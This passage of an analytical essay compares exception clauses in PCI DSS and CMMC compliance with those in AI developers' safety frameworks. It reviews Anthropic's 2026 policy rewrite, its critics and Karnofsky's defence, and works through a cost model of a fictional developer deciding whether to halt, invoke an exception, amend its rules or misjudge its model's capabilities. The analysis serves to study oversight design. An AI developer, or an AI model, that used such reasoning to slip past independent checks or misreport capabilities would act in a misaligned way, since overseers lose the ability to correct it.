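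A contractor with gaps can still get a "conditional" status if it lists them in a plan of action, with tasks, resources and dates. It must also score at least 88 points, 80% of the maximum. Only one-point requirements may go on the plan. The one exception is that a contractor that encrypts its data with a product the government hasn't validated loses three points but may still list the gap. Six requirements can never go on the plan, including escorting visitors, keeping logs of who enters the building, and having a written security plan.

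| Unmet requirements | Score | Conditional status? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 worth one point each | 95 | Yes, if none is among the six |
| 19 worth one point each, plus unvalidated encryption | 88 | Yes, if none is among the six |
| 23 worth one point each | 87 | No, the score is too low |
| One worth five points | 105 | No, the gap is too serious to wait |

The last row shows that a contractor can have the best score in the table and still not qualify, because many small strengths don't make up for one serious weakness.

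The contractor then has 180 days to close the gaps and pass a second assessment of those items. Under a procurement rule in the Federal Register, it can win a contract in the meantime. If it misses the deadline, the conditional status expires. At the highest level, the Pentagon can then use its ordinary contractual remedies, and the contractor can't win more contracts at that level until it earns a new status. Officials decided in advance which gaps could wait and for how long, as with an airliner's repair deadlines.

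The contractor doesn't have to put anything in place of the missing protection during those 180 days. Its plan is "not a substitute for a completed requirement", so the requirement still counts as unmet. Under PCI DSS, however, a company with an accepted substitute has met the requirement.

### Three ways around the deadline

A defence contractor with the hotel's old server couldn't put the gap on a plan of action, because encrypting passwords is a five-point requirement under CMMC. It could instead ask the Pentagon's chief information officer to rule that its gateway is "equally effective". If the officer agreed, an assessor would mark the requirement as met for as long as the contractor's systems stayed the same. This equivalence test is much like the card industry's, except that a government official applies it.

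The scheme has two other exceptions without a fixed end date, and assessors mark the affected requirement as met under both. An *enduring exception* covers equipment that a contractor can't feasibly make compliant, such as medical devices, or test systems that have to match equipment already in the field. The contractor only has to describe it in its security plan, along with any measures that reduce the risk. A *temporary deficiency* usually arises after the contractor has put a protection in place, for instance when an urgent patch leaves a validated encryption product unvalidated. The contractor must show progress towards a fix, but the rule sets "no standard duration".

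The 180-day limit therefore applies to protections that the contractor hasn't finished introducing. It seems right to set the strictest deadline for these, because unfinished work is the gap that a company has the most control over and is most tempted to leave.

A gap with a deadline can be safer than a good substitute without one. Suppose the required control leaves a 1% chance a year that someone steals the data, and having no control leaves a 3% chance. Going without the control for 180 days adds about one percentage point to the total risk (2% × 180/365). A substitute that leaves a 1.2% chance a year adds only 0.2 points a year, but after five years it has added as much risk as the gap did, and it keeps adding more. The substitute is clearly better if a company will need it for only a year or two. A company that expects to need it for ten years should probably replace the old system instead,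 but the card industry's rules don't require this calculation.

### Compliance rates and breaches

Most of the published data on card security comes from the telecoms company Verizon, which assesses PCI compliance and investigates breaches. Verizon also sells advice on compliance, so it gains if businesses believe compliance is difficult and worthwhile.

Information Security Buzz reports that 55.4% of the organisations Verizon assessed in 2016 passed their interim assessment, up from 48.4% in 2015. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that the rate then fell three years in a row, to 27.9% in 2019. American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount* puts the 2019 sample at 334 compliance reports from 60 countries. With that many reports, chance would move the figure by about five points either way, so the fall is too large to be luck. But the organisations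 weren't a random sample of businesses, and a different mix of clients could explain part of the fall. A company that fails an interim assessment may fix the problem before its final one.

Verizon's 2017 report also found that none of the organisations whose card breaches Verizon had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach, and that they did worse than other organisations on ten of the twelve main requirements. The comparison is more persuasive than the first finding, because investigators search hard for failures after a breach and, with so many detailed requirements, will nearly always find one. They would probably also find one at many companies that nobody had attacked.

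Neither finding is much evidence about compensating controls. A company with an accepted substitute counts as compliant, so these rates don't show whether substitutes fail more often than the controls they replace.

There is some reason to worry about the upkeep of substitute controls. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report Key Insights* reports that only about half of the organisations surveyed could sustain regular testing of their networks and applications, and only about half could keep developing and maintaining secure systems. The hotel's gateway depends on somebody inspecting a cabinet every month, whereas encryption built into a server keeps working even if everyone forgets about it.

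### Who pays the assessor

A large merchant typically hires and pays an outside firm to assess it. Critics commonly say that the firm wants to be hired again the next year, and that a merchant who dislikes a strict assessment can look for a more lenient assessor. Compensating controls make this problem worse, because an assessor can hardly overlook a server that sends readable passwords but could easily decide that a doubtful substitute gives a "similar" level of defence.

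The Council's main safeguard is that an assessor who helped to design or install a control can't assess it. This prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a consultant sells a gateway and then certifies it, but the company still pays its assessor. The line between designing and assessing is also blurred, because the Council expects a company and its assessor to "work together" until they agree that a customized control meets its objective. An assessor who repeatedly rejects designs and explains why is arguably helping to design the next one.

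Smaller merchants may have no outside assessor. They can record compensating controls in a self-assessment questionnaire, so they may be judging their own substitutes. The card brands could limit this by requiring an outside review of any compensating control used for more than, say, three years.

CMMC has more safeguards on paper. Nobody may take part in assessing a contractor that they helped prepare for a CMMC assessment in the previous three years. Each team needs at least two certified assessors, and a third from outside the team reviews its work. The government assesses contractors at the highest level and can re-examine any other contractor. If its result differs from the assessor's, the government's result prevails. This power to re-examine and overrule is probably the best protection against a lenient assessor, because a firm that passes a weak client risks being publicly contradicted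 by the government, its most important audience.

Most of these safeguards are now on hold. Outside certification was due to become a general condition of many contracts on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that the Pentagon suspended that step on 13 July for a 60-day review, arguing that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contracting officers must also remove the requirement from contracts that already include it, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026). The suspension was still in force on 31 August, when SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) appeared, and the review's outcome doesn't seem to be public.

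Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves. A contractor at the middle level therefore usually calculates its own score and decides, within 180 days, whether it has closed its gaps. A senior company official must affirm the result. The government still carries out some assessments, and the Justice Department uses the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law, to investigate contractors suspected of falling short, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Reform*. The threat of investigation should deter a company from inventing a score, but it does less to stop an honest manager from overrating a half-finished control, a mistake that outside assessors are meant to catch.

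## Do these clauses make halting optional?

If a developer judges its own substitute safeguards and loses little by judging badly, it will probably halt only when it already wants to. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, more or less accepts this but disputes that a stricter promise would have made anyone safer.

### The charge and who makes it

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, has a model that requires a filter, but the filter isn't ready. It can halt until the filter is ready, or use its exception clause and release the model with a substitute. Halting costs far more than using the substitute. Larkfield also decides for itself whether the substitute is good enough, and faces few consequences if it is wrong. So it will halt only if it has its own reasons to wait, and in that case it would have waited without a rule.

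The same reasoning applies to a policy with no exception clause if the company can rewrite it. Ryan Greenblatt argued this in a LessWrong review of Anthropic's 2023 announcement, written after the Seoul summit of May 2024. In his view, the policy didn't strictly require a pause because Anthropic could always revise it to require less, and he didn't expect the company to stop and wait for sufficient safeguards. His complaint was mainly about honesty. He thought a relatively responsible developer with careless rivals would probably be right to carry on, but he also thought many people, including Anthropic's own employees, expected more caution than they would get.

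Karnofsky's post of 24 February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, drew similar objections. One commenter, Oliver Habryka, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Ulysses had himself bound to resist the Sirens. His main example was an older exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered that "the conditions under which Anthropic commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear". Mowshowitz reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

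After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only meant that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Version 1.0 did set out clear conditions, so his words can be read that way, but most people who hear that a company "commits" to pausing will expect more than a clear description of when it currently plans to pause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite, says that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the policy sound much more ironclad than it proved to be, and that this deserves criticism, though he thinks the exchange with Hubinger is a poor example.

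Mowshowitz drew the broadest conclusion, writing on 1 April 2026 that "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He expects Anthropic to point to its rivals whenever stopping would be costly, and promised to admit his mistake publicly if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next training run by about six weeks may be the first serious candidate for such a pause. But no rule required the delay, so even if it shows that Anthropic is more willing to stop than Mowshowitz thought, it doesn't show that a written promise can make a company stop.

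Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, exaggerates when he says that AI companies have reneged "every single time" they promised to do something expensive for safety later, apart from one case he remembers. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised, and OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because of its framework's Critical threshold. Companies have a much worse record on promises to stop than on promises to build something. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and Google DeepMind removed its sentence about holding back a model, both before the promise had visibly stopped anything.

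### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, writes, "I do not believe that any frontier AI company will actually unilaterally pause" by a significant amount because of one. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He hoped the policies would push companies to build protections quickly, give regulators something tested to copy, and help people agree on how dangerous the models were. If a policy can do all that without forcing anyone to halt, the charge that these clauses make halting optional is true but less damaging than it sounds.

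He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it predicted badly. His best example is the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic employees interpreted differently. Some thought it required the company to stop even technically skilled staff with authorised access from stealing the model weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that version even without its new limits on outgoing data.

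Bad rules also have side effects. Employees who think a requirement is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and safety staff may spend months on compliance that would be better spent on a different danger. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights displaced many small, dull improvements to its general security.

Habryka replied that he had repeatedly told Anthropic employees that no company could protect its models from state-backed hackers on that schedule, and that they had dismissed him. If so, at least one outsider foresaw the mistake. This supports Karnofsky's claim that companies write bad promises but weakens the excuse that they couldn't have known better.

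Karnofsky's next argument is about a company halting while its rivals continue. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for a company whose rivals were racing ahead. The company could continue if it believed that the risk from others was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. These conditions were demanding, and Karnofsky now thinks the clause wrongly assumed that a company would cross an obvious line and the world would react.

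Instead he expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. He writes that a company that stopped in that zone would "look deluded and over-alarmist" while its rivals raised money and hired more easily. He adds that the leader in a race is usually the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that falls behind may also lose influence over regulation.

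Williams and Freund see more value in a lone pause, which they think would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted others to act. I.M.J. McInnis, another commenter on Karnofsky's post, objected that Karnofsky treats political will as something outside Anthropic's influence, when its leaders could help create it by saying that a pause is possible and desirable instead of disparaging the idea. This seems right, because a company that wants the public to take a pause seriously should at least have explained beforehand why one might be needed. But it doesn't answer Karnofsky's point about timing, since a promise to halt at a fixed threshold may force the company to stop before it has persuaded anyone.

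His remaining argument is the hardest to answer. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared a model to be above one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly and done the public little visible good. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave way, though he felt the pressure himself. He has an interest in making the old policy look bad, but people don't usually volunteer that their employer's safety tests were under such pressure, so his testimony deserves some weight.

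If a company is going to proceed anyway, it is better that it does so openly than by convincing itself that the rule doesn't apply. Even Mowshowitz partly agrees, since he thinks breaking the promises openly now shows more integrity than breaking them silently later. In a follow-up post, he relays a reply from a commenter called aysja, who argues that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed, even if it has failed gracefully. The two views are compatible, because pressure on the people who run the tests is a reason both to soften the consequences of a bad result and to let someone else run the tests.

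Anthropic could have kept its old promise and openly invoked its exception when needed. Karnofsky says this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for the protections they could realistically build and another for those the policy required. He also feared that other developers would learn that companies can scrap such promises as soon as they become inconvenient, and that using the exception "doesn't actually result in anyone being concerned".

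### A worked example

The penalty for using the exception that would make a developer prefer to halt depends on how much delay costs. Suppose delay costs Larkfield 10 units of money a month, its filter will be ready in three months, and the interim measures cost 4 units. Halting then costs 30 units and using the exception costs 4, so Larkfield will prefer to halt only if it expects a penalty of more than 26 units, whether in fines, lost customers or trouble with its own staff.

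Suppose the exception lasts one month, after which Larkfield must halt until the filter is ready. Larkfield pays 4 for the interim measures and 20 for the remaining two months of delay, so using the exception costs 24 plus the penalty. Any penalty above 6 makes halting from the start cheaper.

| Exception lasts | Interim measures | Delay still to come | Cost before any penalty | Halting is cheaper if the penalty exceeds |
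|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| 2 months | 4 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 month | 4 | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| 12 days | 4 | 26 | 30 | 0 |

In general, the penalty must exceed the monthly cost of delay times the number of months the exception lasts, minus the cost of the interim measures. If the exception ends before the filter is ready, it makes no difference whether the filter is three months away or ten, because Larkfield avoids the cost of delay only while the exception lasts.

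The penalty here is an expected one, meaning its size multiplied by the chance that Larkfield has to pay it. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a weak substitute, the actual penalty must exceed 130 to deter a three-month exception (130 × 0.2 = 26), or 30 to deter a one-month exception.

California's fines look small on this scale. The smallest company that the state requires to follow its own framework takes in about $42 million a month. If delaying one model cost it a tenth of that, 10 units would be $4.2 million, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be about 2.4 units. One fine wouldn't deter a one-month exception even if the company were certain to pay it, and the same fine would matter less to a larger developer.

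### Harm, reputation and good substitutes

The example counts only Larkfield's costs. Suppose the substitute is weak and exposes the public to expected harm worth 50 over three months. The total cost to everyone is then 54 with the exception and 30 with a halt, but Larkfield bears only 4 of the 54. If a good substitute reduces the expected harm to 1, the total with the exception is 5, and halting would cost 25 more. A sensible rule would prevent the first release and permit the second. A penalty for *any* use of the exception would discourage both, so the penalty should depend on the quality of the substitute.

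Larkfield may also care about the public. If it counts each unit of public harm as equal to a little over half a unit of its own costs, it will halt rather than use the weak substitute, even with no penalty (0.52 × 50 = 26). How well the same clause works can therefore depend on how much a company cares about public safety. Outsiders can't observe that, and it may change with the company's leadership or finances.

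Reputation is harder to measure. A company gains from a promise to halt before it has to keep that promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says Anthropic and its staff used the old commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas thinks the policy played some role in recruitment but disputes the point about regulation, because he saw the voluntary commitments as a way to get similar rules into law.

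A company that breaks its word may lose some of these benefits, and for a voluntary promise this is most of the penalty. Mowshowitz writes that the enforcement mechanism was always that "people will get mad at you". In February 2026 people did get angry, and Anthropic kept its new policy, presumably because it thought the anger would harm it less than keeping the promises would. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post wrote that critics were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI, which the commenter thought took safety less seriously. If that is common, the easiest way for a company to avoid the penalty is to promise very little.

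The cost of delay may also rise over time. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the first month might cost Larkfield 5 and the third 30. An exception that covered only the first month would then save Larkfield very little, while one that covered the third would save it enough to be worth arguing hard for.

### Two other ways out

Larkfield has more than two choices. It can also amend its framework, or decide that its model never crossed the threshold.

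Suppose the exception lasts a month and carries an expected penalty of 10, so using it costs 34 and halting costs 30. If amending the rule would cost Larkfield only 12, in staff time and bad publicity, it will do that instead, and the stricter exception won't have led to a halt. Greenblatt objected to a move of this kind in May 2025, when Anthropic loosened its insider requirement shortly before activating ASL-3. Freezing the requirements for any model already in testing would prevent this.

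Denying that the model crossed the threshold is harder to prevent. If halting is the only alternative, a favourable test result is worth 30 to Larkfield. With the easy three-month exception and no penalty, it is worth only 4, because Larkfield could proceed legitimately under the exception and lose only 4. With the one-month exception, it is worth at least 24. These figures illustrate Karnofsky's argument about pressure. Every tightening of an exception gives the company more reason to misjudge its own models. The best answer is probably to have independent testers decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and to punish a hidden misjudgement much more heavily than an open but mistaken use of the exception.

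### Conditions that change the decision

Outside approval does the most to keep halting from becoming optional, because it takes the final decision away from the company that would pay for a halt. Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of approving Larkfield's weak substitute, and Larkfield must halt if the regulator refuses. Applying costs Larkfield 25 on average (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 34), which is less than the cost of halting straight away. Larkfield will therefore apply, but it will have to halt 70% of the time.

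The approval requirement also gives Larkfield a reason to build a better substitute. If Larkfield approved its own measures, it would choose the version that costs 4. Under a competent regulator, a version that costs 8 and has a 90% chance of approval would cost 11 on average (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 38), less than half the expected cost of the cheaper version.

All this depends on the approver being able to refuse. In his follow-up post on the rewrite, Mowshowitz counts the approvals now required from Anthropic's executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust among the most important provisions. He is less confident in the trust itself, given its membership and Anthropic's past conduct. An approver who has never refused anything might have rightly approved good proposals, but might equally be a formality.

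A time limit changes the decision only if it holds. If Larkfield can renew its one-month exception twice without a fresh decision, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 6 back to 26. The limit also needs a default action when it expires, such as automatic withdrawal of the model. Otherwise Larkfield can keep selling the model while its managers discuss what to do, and each week of discussion saves it about 2.3 units. If withdrawal is automatic, putting off the decision saves nothing. Airlines and nuclear plants work under deadlines of this kind, and staff who have to ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor don't need to persuade anyone first.

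Publication matters if somebody reacts to it. It can raise the chance of discovery in the example from 20% to nearly 100%, which makes any given penalty nearly five times as effective. There is also some direct evidence that publication influences decisions. In 2025, Anthropic published a report explaining why its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, according to Karnofsky, staff discussing whether to change the classifiers or exempt a customer from them have often pointed out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". He thinks this discourages changes that raise the risk without ruling any of them out.

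This evidence comes from one company, and from an employee who favours replacing binding rules with published reports. It also concerns small decisions, where having to write an awkward paragraph is a substantial deterrent. That is unlikely to decide whether a company halts when halting would take several months off its lead. Reports published before release should influence a company more than reports published afterwards, because customers and officials can respond while it still has something to lose by ignoring them.

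### Conditions that mostly record it

Notifying the board changes little if it happens after the release or if the board can't reverse the decision to release. Notifying directors beforehand is better, because an executive may drop a weak proposal rather than defend it to them. But directors share the company's interest in releasing the model on time, so their reaction probably adds less to the expected penalty for proceeding than a regulator's would.

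Requiring a written rationale also does little to deter a company from proceeding, because a company that wants to release a model can nearly always find somebody to write down a reason. Still, Karnofsky, who worked on the ASL-3 report, found that gathering the information in one place showed the company its biggest remaining weaknesses. A dated rationale also helps a later investigator tell an honest mistake from an excuse, which makes it easier to penalize bad judgement.

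Requiring a company to notify its board and write down its reasons each time it uses an exception also has a modest benefit, because the company has to notice that it is using one. Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm, an effect he compared to boiling a frog. Repeated notices within a year might lead a director to ask why the safeguards are always late.

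### What would count as evidence

The 2025 studies by Coggins and colleagues and by Stelling and colleagues both found that the frameworks' wording leaves developers a lot of discretion, which supports the charge that halting is optional as the frameworks are written. Neither study shows how often developers use that discretion to release a model they should have held back.

To measure that, a researcher would need to know when each late safeguard was due, what the company did in the meantime, who approved it, and how well the substitute worked. The researcher could then compare decisions made under strict and loose conditions. The comparison would still be difficult, because the companies that accept strict conditions may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway.

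The halts of 2026 don't settle whether these clauses make halting optional, because managers chose most of them without a rule that required them to. Even if halting were optional, we would expect companies that already wanted to stop to do so. The best evidence that it isn't optional would be a halt that a rule imposed over managers' objections. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra come closest, since the company tied them to its framework, but OpenAI also decided when it had done enough to lift them. The D.C. Cook nuclear plant is a clearer case, because its owner wanted more time for a repair and the regulator's staff intended to refuse.
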